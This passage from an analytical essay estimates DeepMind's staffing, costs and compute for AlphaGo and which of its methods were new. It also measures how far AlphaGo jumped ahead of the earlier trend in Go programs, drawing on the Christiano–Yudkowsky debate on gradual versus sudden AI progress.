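More importantly, IBM's people all worked on one machine, while Go programmers were divided among rival programs, including several whose code was secret, and duplicated a lot of work. Baudiš started Pachi from scratch in 2007 partly because he didn't know about some of the existing open-source programs. Ideas spread between teams, and both Fuego and Pachi used playout rules similar to MoGo's, but each team still had to write, tune and test its own version.

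IBM could also design hardware around its program. The Go teams could not afford to, so they bought or borrowed general-purpose processors. Chess also had a large commercial and amateur scene outside IBM, so Deep Blue's staff was only part of the total effort on chess, while the Go estimate is meant to cover all the leading programs.

Chess offers only a partial check on whether a sudden investment produces a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. But its ratings come from a Swedish association that tests chess software on standard hardware, so they leave out Deep Blue, which used custom chips. The ratings cover programs that people could run at home and don't show whether IBM's money put Deep Blue ahead of the trend.

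## What did DeepMind and Google put into AlphaGo?

DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while the other leading Go programs had one to three each. Its advantage in computing power was much larger, though the size depends on whether one counts the computers that played the matches or the ones that trained the networks. Neither DeepMind nor Google has published the project's cost. AlphaGo Fan probably cost a few million dollars, mostly in salaries, while AlphaGo Zero may have used several million dollars' worth of computing alone.

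### The people

Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in 2010. According to notes from the University of Alberta, David Silver consulted for the company from its start and joined full-time in 2013 as head of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs improve by trial and error. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That December, Silver, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang and Ilya Sutskever released a paper on a deep neural network that predicted the moves of expert Go players.

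The paper that introduced AlphaGo came out 13 months later with 20 authors, 18 of them at DeepMind and 2 at Google. Silver and colleagues list eight people who worked on the search, twelve on the neural networks and four on the system for measuring the program's strength, with several in more than one group. Just three of the 20 are listed only as managers, advisers or writers. Silver mentioned a team of 15 in a DeepMind video, so the usual range for the team's size in early 2016 was 15 to 20. None of these figures shows how many people worked on Go full-time.

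The AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017 has 17 authors, ten of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper. The seven new authors include Fan Hui, AlphaGo's former opponent, who helped build the evaluation system and advised on the project.

At least four of the original 20 had published research on computer Go before the project began:

- Silver, a contributor to Fuego, had written papers with MoGo's Sylvain Gelly since 2007.
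- Huang had worked with Crazy Stone's Rémi Coulom on how programs should divide their thinking time and how to improve their playouts.
- Thore Graepel had co-written a 2006 paper on predicting Go moves from patterns of stones.
- Sutskever had trained neural networks to imitate Go experts in 2008.

The AlphaGo team also thanked Rémi Munos, another of MoGo's developers, for advice. DeepMind had some of the field's specialists working together, along with engineers who could build large distributed systems. The earlier programmers were split among rival teams, so DeepMind had an advantage that a head count doesn't show.

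### Did the team grow before or after the first results?

If DeepMind built a large team first and good results followed, the size of the team could have caused the breakthrough. But if a few people got good results and managers then gave them more staff, the method's success partly explains the team's size.

Judging by the author lists, the first promising result seems to have come from a small group, and the improvement that followed came as the team grew. The network from the four-author paper won 11% of its games against Pachi, even though it picked its moves without searching and Pachi searched at length before every move. By November 2015, when the larger group submitted its paper to *Nature*, an improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, again without searching.

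Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh independently trained a similar network at about the same time. It won 12% of its games against Fuego, which was slightly weaker than Pachi. So the first step did not require a large team or a company of Google's size.

This evidence is limited because author lists do not show when people joined, and others at DeepMind may have been working on the search or on a value network before December 2014. The value network also first appeared in the 20-author paper, so that part may well have needed a larger team. Most likely, a few specialists found a promising approach and DeepMind then paid for many more people to develop it quickly.

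Suppose four people worked on Go for the second half of 2014, and 15 to 20 people for the first nine months of 2015. If they all spent between half and all of their time on it, AlphaGo Fan took roughly 7 to 17 person-years of labour. The top of that range is probably too high, because the team would have grown gradually during 2015. Even 17 person-years is below the 24 to 48 estimated earlier for IBM's work on Deep Blue.

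### What did it cost?

Google reportedly paid more than $500 million for DeepMind. That price is a poor measure of spending on Go, because Google bought a company with many research projects and the money went to the previous owners. It does show that DeepMind had an owner that could afford far more than any earlier backer of a Go program.

DeepMind's UK accounts are closer to a budget, but they cover the entire company. For 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match, they show roughly £105 million in staff and related costs and a loss of more than £90 million. If 20 people worked on AlphaGo at an assumed $300,000 each, they would account for $6 million a year, or about 4% of those staff costs. The loss is even less informative, since much of DeepMind's income came from other Google companies at prices they agreed among themselves.

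Separating AlphaGo's cost from other spending would require records of how staff divided their time and how much Google charged for computing in its data centres. Neither DeepMind nor Google has released them.

On a rough estimate, most of the money for AlphaGo Fan probably went on people. According to the published training times, training its networks took 50 graphics processors (GPUs) about 29 days, or 34,800 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, one complete round of training would have cost about $35,000. The team must have run many experiments that it did not publish, but even 50 rounds would have cost less than $2 million. The 7 to 17 person-years of labour would have cost $2 million to $5 million at $300,000 each.

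Computing was a much larger expense for AlphaGo Zero. Carey (2018) estimated its total computing cost at around $10 million, including trial runs, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. The estimate combines a statement by Hassabis with Google's rental price for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designed for neural networks.

| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $35 million | Buying the hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero | Hassabis's statement; other DeepMind projects shared the hardware |
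| $10–30 million | AlphaGo Zero's share of that hardware, plus electricity and other costs | Carey's guess at the share |
| $35 million | The final training run at public rental prices | $6.50 per TPU per hour |
| About $3 million | The final training run at Google's own cost | Assumes Google paid a tenth of the public price |
| $3–10 million | The final run and earlier experiments at Google's own cost | Carey's allowance for experiments |

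The two $35 million figures match by coincidence, since one is a purchase price and the other a rental bill. The rental bill implies about 5.4 million TPU-hours, or 5,600 chips running throughout the 40-day final run.

That number of chips is plausible. In a shorter, three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves per game, that means about 1,500 games at once. If each game used four TPUs, as AlphaGo Zero did in its matches, the run would have needed about 6,000. DeepMind's December 2017 paper on AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess, gives 5,000 TPUs for the same job.

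The price is less certain. Google charged $6.50 an hour for a board with four newer chips, so applying that rate to every chip probably overstates the cost. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Hassabis's figure is much higher, but it covered equipment that several projects shared. A range of $3 million to $10 million seems reasonable for AlphaGo Zero's computing, but it could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

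### The computers that played the matches

Earlier Go programs ran on ordinary processors (CPUs). AlphaGo also needed GPUs, because a deep network requires far more arithmetic than a simple playout. Its policy network took about 3 milliseconds to evaluate a position, roughly 1,500 times as long as the 2 microseconds taken by the pattern-based method that chose moves in its playouts.

The single-machine version of AlphaGo Fan had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. One central machine stored the search tree and sent positions to the others, where CPUs played games to the end and GPUs ran the policy and value networks. DeepMind also tested a larger version with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. In the same tests, Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs, Pachi and Fuego on 16 each, and Zen on 8. DeepMind gave each rival the best single-machine setup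 that the program could use.

Renting AlphaGo Fan's hardware would have cost about $300 an hour, assuming prices of 10 cents per CPU-hour and $1 per GPU-hour. A three-hour game would have cost roughly $900, which is more than MoGo's supercomputer games cost, but a university could still have afforded it. The greater advantage was having such machines available every day for testing.

For the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind replaced the GPUs with 48 TPUs, which let AlphaGo Lee evaluate positions faster. TPUs are the only resource in this comparison that a team outside Google could not have bought or rented in 2016, although it could have used more GPUs instead.

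AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each played on a single machine with 4 TPUs. Andy Okun, reporting on the 2017 match against Ke Jie, wrote that Silver said AlphaGo Master ran on one TPU and used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. The two accounts are consistent if "one TPU" meant a board with four chips, since 4 is a twelfth of AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs, which is close to a tenth.

### The computers that trained the networks

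DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan's main networks in three stages, each on 50 GPUs:

1. The policy network learned to predict human moves. It trained for about three weeks on 28.4 million positions, taken from games between strong amateurs on KGS.
2. A copy of the policy network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. This took one day and about 1.3 million games.
3. The value network learned to predict winners. It trained for a week on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

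On a single GPU, this would have taken about four years. In *Paper discussion*, a Go forum thread from January 2016, a programmer called pasky calculated that the first stage alone needed 150 GPU-weeks. But pasky also guessed that one GPU-week would be enough to predict more than half of expert moves correctly, compared with DeepMind's 57%. If so, a small team could have reached most of DeepMind's accuracy cheaply, and DeepMind's extra hardware added the last few percentage points. Those points mattered because small gains in prediction made AlphaGo much stronger.

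The published times leave out some of the work. DeepMind had to generate the 30 million games for the value network, which would have taken another 23 days on 50 GPUs at the pace of stage 2. That is probably an upper limit, since stage 2 also spent time updating the network. The team also went through at least part of the process twice, using the first value network to improve the second round of self-play.

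AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and trained for several months. Its value network learned from games that the complete program played against itself, and DeepMind repeated this process several times. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. A three-day run produced the version that beat AlphaGo Lee, and a 40-day run with a network twice as deep produced the version that beat AlphaGo Master.

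Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

| Version | Hardware in matches | Training compute (FLOP) | Published training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 29 days on 50 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ | Several months |
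| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ | – |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 40 days |

The table's training compute figure for AlphaGo Zero is only a third of the figure for AlphaGo Lee, but it almost certainly leaves out self-play, which accounted for nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's computing. If the figure were complete, it would be strong evidence for the breakthrough explanation.

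This can be checked from the published details. The network in the 40-day run had about 47 million weights in its main layers and applied each one at all 361 points of the board. With one multiplication and one addition each time, a single evaluation takes about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ operations. Learning from a position takes about three times as many, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. Silver and colleagues report 3.1 million updates, each using 2,048 positions, so the learning took

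$$3.1 \times 10^{6} \times 2{,}048 \times 3 \times 3.4 \times 10^{10} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, exactly Epoch AI's figure. To produce those positions, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games with 1,600 simulations per move, and each simulation required roughly one evaluation. At 200 moves per game, the self-play took

$$29 \times 10^{6} \times 200 \times 1{,}600 \times 3.4 \times 10^{10} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

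operations. That is nearly 500 times as many as the learning. Anyone who wanted to repeat the run would have had to pay for both, so the larger number is the right one for a comparison of resources. The figure for AlphaGo Master probably has the same gap, since it used the same training algorithm.

### Why AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero look like outliers

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute, over ten times as much as any earlier AI model. No other model passed that level until Meena, a Google language model, in 2020. OpenAI calculated that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero.

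The most detailed analysis of the trend in training compute, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), uses estimates for 123 notable AI systems. From 2010, training compute doubled about every six months. In late 2015 a separate group of much larger models appeared, starting with AlphaGo Fan, which the paper attributes to the bigger budgets of large companies. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than even this group.

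To test how much the two programs distorted the trend, Sevilla and colleagues looked only at models that set a new record for training compute. A steady exponential trend explained 66% of the variation among the record-setters from 2016 to 2022 with both programs included, and 93% without them. Removing the programs also let more later models count as records, so the two percentages come from slightly different sets, each with fewer than ten models.

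The excess came mainly from how AlphaGo got its training data. Most image and language programs of the time learned from material people had already produced. AlphaGo Zero had to create its own examples, using about 1,600 network evaluations for every move. A Go program can generate as many games as its owner will pay for, so the limit was DeepMind's willingness to spend rather than a shortage of data.

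The outlier finding calls for caution. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident that the group is distinct. They also found no consistent trend among game-playing programs, whose training compute varied enormously. On Epoch AI's current figures, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are not outliers. If self-play is left out, Google's 2016 translation system, at $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With self-play included, AlphaGo Zero used almost 50 times as much as the translation system. The outlier finding therefore holds up as a statement about how much compute DeepMind used.

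### DeepMind compared with an earlier team

The table compares AlphaGo Fan with a typical leading program of the Monte Carlo era. The labour figure for earlier teams is the estimated 3 to 10 person-years for 2014 divided among seven programs. DeepMind's figure assumes that 15 to 20 people spent between half and all of their time on Go. Staff costs assume $300,000 per person-year at DeepMind and $100,000 elsewhere.

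| Resource | AlphaGo Fan in 2015 | Typical earlier team | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 15–20 | 1–3 | 5–20 |
| Person-years of work per year | 7.5–20 | 0.4–1.4 | 5–50 |
| Staff cost per year | $2.3–6 million | $40,000–140,000 | 16–150 |
| CPUs in a match | 1,202 | 8–32 | 38–150 |
| GPUs in a match | 176 | 0 | – |
| Match compute, counting a GPU as 50 CPUs | About 10,000 | 8–32 | 310–1,250 |
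| GPU-days to train the networks | 1,450 | 0 | – |

The figure of 50 CPUs per GPU is a rough guess for neural-network arithmetic. An older program could not have used the GPUs without being rewritten, so this row measures the computing power DeepMind had, not how much a rival would have gained from it.

A few earlier teams came closer than most to the scale of AlphaGo's hardware. MoGo's borrowed supercomputer had about two-thirds as many CPUs as AlphaGo Fan, and Pachi's developers also ran tests on a large cluster. DeepMind's new contribution was a large supply of GPUs and enough people to make use of them.

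The investment explanation is about the total effort on Go, so DeepMind's effort should also be compared with that of the other leading programs combined. Those programs received about 3 to 10 person-years of work a year, and DeepMind added 7.5 to 20, multiplying the total by about 2 to 8. This increase was large, but much smaller than the increase in computing power.

Staffing also explains little of the gains after October 2015. Between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero, the number of authors fell from 20 to 17 and the match hardware shrank to a single machine. Training compute rose roughly 800-fold, counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play. The training method changed too, so the resource figures alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from the extra compute.

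## Which of AlphaGo's methods were new?

Nearly every part of AlphaGo Fan had an earlier version. The main novelty was a value network that worked on the full-size board. AlphaGo Zero later added a new training loop, in which the network learned from moves chosen by the program's own search.

### Predicting expert moves

Programmers had tried for years to predict where a strong player would move next. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reviews the earlier attempts, most of which matched the position against a large library of stone patterns, though a few used small neural networks. The DeepMind and Google team's first Go paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), came out the same month. Both teams used deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors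 at every point of the board.

The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the human move. The programs used different collections of games, so small differences mean little.

| Date | Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Small neural network with hand-built inputs | 25% |
| 2007 | Pattern library, used in Crazy Stone | 35% |
| 2008 | Convolutional network with one hidden layer | 35% |
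| 2013 | Pattern library with a more flexible ranking formula | 41% |
| December 2014 | 8-layer network (Clark and Storkey) | 44% |
| December 2014 | 12-layer network (Maddison and colleagues) | 55% |
| October 2015 | 13-layer network in AlphaGo Fan | 55% |

The jump in accuracy therefore came almost a year before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and it came largely from making an old kind of network bigger. Maddison and colleagues tried several sizes. A small 3-layer network predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3% of its games against GnuGo. A 3-layer network with eight times as many pattern detectors per layer predicted 48% and won 62%, and the 12-layer network predicted 55% and won 97%. They wrote that earlier Go networks had not used recent gains in computing power. Image recognition researchers had already shown in 2012 that large, deep networks worked much better than small ones.

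The 11-point gap between the two 2014 networks probably overstates the difference in skill. Clark and Storkey left the previous moves out of their network's input so that it would base its predictions on the stones on the board instead of favoring points near the last move. In a later DeepMind test, adding how recently each stone had been played to a network's input raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 54.7%, but its win rate against AlphaGo's policy network rose only from 25% to 30% when both played without search.

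The 57% accuracy that Silver and colleagues reported in the 2016 paper came from a larger network than the one DeepMind used in matches. The larger network averaged its outputs over eight rotations and reflections of the board, and it took more than ten times as long per position. A version of AlphaGo that used it in search won only 5% of games against the match version.

Maddison and colleagues also connected their network to MCTS. The network could evaluate only about 850 positions a second (128 in 0.15 seconds), while the search ran 47,000 playouts a second. So they let the search continue while a GPU evaluated queued positions, and added the network's move probabilities to the tree as they arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, this program beat the network alone in 87% of games. AlphaGo Fan used the same basic arrangement.

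The idea was not secret or hard to think of. Clark and Storkey called it the obvious next step for their own network and thought the result might surpass existing programs.

### Learning from self-play

Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from its own games in the 1950s. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon. According to a 2002 book review in the ICGA Journal, it learned only by playing itself and needed just a shallow search to beat the best humans. TD-Gammon thus already combined self-play, search and a neural network that judged positions.

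The same approach had given much weaker results in Go. In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by self-play to predict who would control each part of the board, and it beat a very simple program called Wally. In 1996 Markus Enzenberger, later Fuego's lead programmer, introduced NeuroGo, which matched GnuGo on a 9-by-9 board but reached only about 13 kyu on the full-size board.

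AlphaGo Fan used REINFORCE, a standard method from 1992. After each game of self-play, the computer makes the winner's moves slightly more likely in similar positions and the loser's slightly less likely. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitated humans.

AlphaGo played better when its search used the network trained to imitate human moves than when it used the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to favor a single best move. AlphaGo Fan therefore used the self-play network mainly to produce training games for the value network.

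### Why a value network was hard to build

Many researchers had doubted that a program could learn to evaluate Go positions. Keh-Hsun Chen, a computer scientist who edited a special Go issue of the ICGA Journal in 2002, wrote that nobody had developed a reasonably good evaluation function for complex positions. He also wrote that programs were unlikely to imitate strong players' positional reading in the foreseeable future.

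A single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so two nearly identical positions can have opposite winners. Most earlier learned evaluation functions gave each feature of the position, such as a small pattern of stones, a fixed number of points and added them up. But the same pattern can be valuable in one position and worthless in another. A deep network can represent this, because each layer combines the outputs of the layer before it.

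The other difficulty was training data. A game of 200 moves gives a policy network 200 different answers to learn, but it gives a value network only one, the winner. DeepMind's collection of human games had 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games, so an average of about 184 positions shared each result. Successive positions differ by one stone, so a network can do well in training by memorising how each game ended. It then does badly on games it has not seen, which is called overfitting.

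DeepMind's first value network overfit its training games. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the actual result, was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones.

The solution was to take only one position from each game. DeepMind generated more than 30 million games as follows:

1. The computer picked a move number at random, from 1 to 450.
2. The human-imitating network played both sides up to that point.
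3. The computer made one random legal move, to add variety.
4. The self-play network played both sides to the end.
5. The computer saved the position after the random move, along with the winner, and discarded the rest.

With this data the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions, so there was very little overfitting.

The value network learned to predict who would win if the self-play network played both sides. Ordinary playouts estimate the same thing, but with a much weaker player. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the self-play network, and took 15,000 times less computation. The value network was therefore new as a much faster way to get the kind of estimate Go programs had relied on since 2006.

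Throwing away most of every game was expensive, and DeepMind later found another solution. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained one network to predict both moves and winners from human games, and gave errors about the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight. This avoided overfitting without 30 million new games. A small team could have afforded that method much more easily, but DeepMind didn't publish it until two years after the match with Fan Hui.

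### How AlphaGo chooses a move

When AlphaGo Fan's search reaches a position at the edge of its tree, it evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate $v$, and a fast playout gives a result $z$. Both use a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program mixes them with the formula

$$V = (1-\lambda)v + \lambda z$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the playout. DeepMind set it to 0.5. If the value network gives 0.6 but the playout ends in a loss, the position scores $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.2$. Tesauro's backgammon work and a Scrabble program had earlier used a related method, in which the program stops a playout early and estimates the result.

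A move's value, $Q$, is the average of these scores over all the simulations that passed through it. In the next simulation the program picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + cP\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant, which was 5 against Fan Hui. This is a variant of a rule that Christopher Rosin published in 2011.

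Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.4, an average score of 0.10 and 60 tries, which give it a bonus of 0.33 and a total of 0.43. Move B has a probability of 0.05, an average score of 0.15 and 5 tries, which give it a bonus of 0.42 and a total of 0.57. The search therefore tries B next. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.05, so the search doesn't try it yet. Under the older UCB1 rule, an untried move has an infinite bonus, and a program that follows the rule strictly must try every legal move at least once.

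The search can still try unlikely moves if it runs long enough. Move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol is a famous example. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers estimated the probability of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. With AlphaGo Fan's settings, a move with that probability gets a bonus of 0.05 after the search has tried other moves 10,000 times, and 0.5 after a million.

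### How much did the new part add?

DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, all on the same single machine with five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network used simple patterns to suggest moves.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
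| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The program in the second row is close to the combination that Maddison and colleagues tried in 2014. It rated 487 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the test. Adding the value network, which was new in 2015, gained another 474 points, about half of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone on a single machine.

The policy network, which had a longer history in Go than the value network, improved AlphaGo even more. Added alone to the version with only playouts, it raised the rating by 959 points, while the value network raised it by 620.

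These comparisons do not completely separate method from hardware, because AlphaGo had more processors than Crazy Stone, including GPUs. But in the third row, AlphaGo used no playouts and still won 74% of its games against Crazy Stone. This shows that, despite the old doubts about evaluation, a learned evaluation could replace playouts and still beat the best earlier programs.

### What AlphaGo Zero simplified

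AlphaGo Zero dropped several methods used in earlier versions. It learned without human games, ran no playouts, and used one network to predict both move probabilities and the likely winner. Its inputs were the stones on the board and the recent positions, whereas earlier versions also received hand-designed information, such as whether a move would capture stones.

The training method was simpler too. At first the network's settings were random. The program then repeated three steps:

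1. It played games against itself, using a tree search of 1,600 simulations to choose each move.
2. The computer adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to the actual winners.
3. The program used the improved network in its next searches, which made those searches stronger.

This works because a search usually finds better moves than the network alone. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search spends 60% of its simulations on it, training raises the 10%. For each position, the computer tries to reduce

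$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

where $v$ is the predicted result, $z$ the actual one, $p_a$ the network's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ the probability the search gave that move. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The full formula also has a small penalty for large network weights.

This loop also had predecessors. Its general form, policy iteration, dates from 1960. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a network to copy the moves of a tree search in Atari video games, but their search never used the network, so the search could not improve as the network did. DeepMind had used part of the loop in AlphaGo Lee, whose value network learned from games that the full program played against itself. AlphaGo Zero was the first version of AlphaGo to learn both its moves and its evaluations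 from such games, starting from random play.

Much of the gain came from a better network design. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, a design from image recognition in which shortcuts between layers make very deep networks easier to train. When DeepMind trained different designs on the same set of games, switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and using one network instead of two added about 600 more.

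That total of about 1,200 points is close to the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Master had the new network design and training loop, but it still used human games, playouts and hand-designed inputs. Most of the improvement therefore did not require removing these, although removing them made the method easier to apply to other games. Silver and Hassabis give the new algorithm most of the credit for AlphaGo Zero's strength. The design test suggests that the network also mattered a great deal, though every design in the test was trained on games the new algorithm had produced.

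Tree search also remained essential. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, and 5,185 with it.

### Can familiar parts produce a sudden jump?

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, describes AlphaGo as a combination of "fairly standard pieces", most of which her students already know. On this reading, the new idea was to add learned networks to the search, and DeepMind's achievement was to do so at very large scale and with careful engineering. This is mostly right for the policy network, but it understates how new the value network was. The obvious way to train a value network had failed, so DeepMind had to find another.

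Even if AlphaGo's parts had all been standard, that would not settle whether money or method mattered more. Getting many parts to work together takes skilled staff and a lot of testing, which favours the investment explanation. But standard parts are available to everyone, so a rival might have needed only the right combination, which favours method. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), suggests two reasons other groups could not simply build their own AlphaGo Zero: Google had chips that others could not get, and DeepMind was unusually good at making existing ideas, such as residual networks, work. Money can buy chips and hire experts, but it does not guarantee that the experts will find the right combination.

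Building on known methods does not guarantee gradual progress either. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one, so its effects should arrive more gradually. In a 2021 debate with him, Yudkowsky replied that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not perform 95% as well as one with all 20. He gave AlphaGo as an example, saying it contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

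The tests with parts removed support Yudkowsky's general point. Adding one component, the value network, to a program that already had a policy network and tree search made it about two amateur dan stronger. A better evaluation can have this large an effect because the search uses it thousands of times before each move. The number of new ideas in a program is therefore a poor guide to how much stronger it will be.

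However, the same tests show that weaker versions of AlphaGo could have filled part of the gap. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, and the version that beat Fan Hui about 3,140. DeepMind measured two versions in between: one without a value network at 2,416 and the complete single-machine program at 2,890. DeepMind made the first by removing the value network from the finished program, so its rating does not show when the team first reached that level. But if DeepMind had published similar versions during 2015, outsiders would have seen several improvements in quick succession, rather than the 2014 move-prediction network followed 13 months later by a program that had beaten a professional.

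## How far ahead of the earlier trend was AlphaGo?

AlphaGo Fan was about three to six years ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs. AlphaGo Zero, two years later, was probably about ten years ahead. These leads include the effect of everything DeepMind's money bought. Their size depends on which older program the comparison starts from and how many Elo points count as one stone.

### The earlier pace: about one stone a year

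*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. It came out almost two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so nobody could have picked the data to make AlphaGo look more or less impressive.

Grace used several kinds of evidence, including the Ing challenges, which suggest that programs improved by a little under a stone a year in the 1990s. The handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another three years it did not fall at all. Some of this unevenness came from the prizes, which moved in steps of two stones.

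Ranks on the KGS server are a better record, because programs earned them in many games against people. Grace found that after Zen began playing there in 2009, it gained close to one dan a year. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives a slightly faster rate, from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, listed a rank only if a program had held it for at least 20 rated games in a row, and its list also shows a gain of about one rank a year.

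The evidence for the 1980s is much weaker. David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, warned that programs rarely entered human tournaments before they joined KGS, so they had no ratings. For those years Grace relied on guesses by Fotland and the wiki's contributors. The KGS tournament records begin only in 2005.

Hardware also changed throughout the period, and programmers tended to use more powerful machines for important tournaments. The pace of one stone a year therefore reflects both faster computers and better software, and Grace thought each contributed roughly half.

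### The slowdown before AlphaGo

Programs improved more slowly in the last few years before AlphaGo. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan on KGS in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014, and neither it nor Zen had a higher rank when DeepMind tested them in 2015. Each rank covers a range of strength about one dan wide, so the real gain over those three and a half years could have been anything from almost nothing to almost two dan. Even a gain of two dan would have been little more than half the earlier pace.

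Go players had expected faster progress. In a poll in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 19 of 30 voters thought a program would consistently hold 6 dan within a year, but it took almost three.

Because of the slowdown, a trend of one stone a year may overstate how fast the older programs were improving, and AlphaGo's lead may be larger than the estimates below. At the slower pace of one dan every three and a half years, programs would have needed about 50 years to get from Crazy Stone's 2015 level to AlphaGo Zero's. However, that pace comes from a single step between two ranks, which is far too little data for such a calculation.

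### Christiano's first estimate

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed in an online chat how suddenly AI might advance. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's jump, and estimated its size roughly as follows:

1. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and reached 4 to 5 dan in 2012.
2. AlphaGo Fan was 4 to 5 stones stronger four years later. Extra match compute explained one of those stones, so this version was close to the trend.
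3. DeepMind's best program gained about 8 more stones, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend.
4. Match compute explained about 3 of those, which left a lead of perhaps 6 years.
5. DeepMind's ratings probably overstated the gain a little, so the lead was about 5 years.

Christiano called the best program AlphaZero, but his figures come from the October 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is the more general program that DeepMind introduced two months later in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

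The second step slightly understates AlphaGo Fan's lead. In the ratings that Silver and colleagues published in 2016, AlphaGo Fan was 5.3 stones above Crazy Stone, at 230 points a stone. Running on many machines instead of one accounted for 1.1 of those stones. But DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan, and a 5 dan program from 2012 would have been about a stone weaker. AlphaGo Fan therefore gained about 6.3 stones on the 2012 program in less than four years, or 5.2 without the extra machines, which is about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

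Christiano also said that AlphaGo Fan was a poor guide to the full jump. It was little more than a prototype and was still improving very fast, so he went on to look at AlphaGo Zero.

### From five years to ten

Two and a half hours later, after Yudkowsky had questioned the use of stones, Christiano repeated the calculation in Elo points. He took the earlier pace to be about 200 points a year and put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

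$$\frac{3{,}200}{200} = 16 \text{ years of progress} \qquad 16 - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead}$$

He subtracted at least two years for match compute, and an unstated amount because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences. That left 7 to 9 years. He later said that his best guess, all things considered, was probably 10 years, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He did not show how he got from 7–9 to 10.

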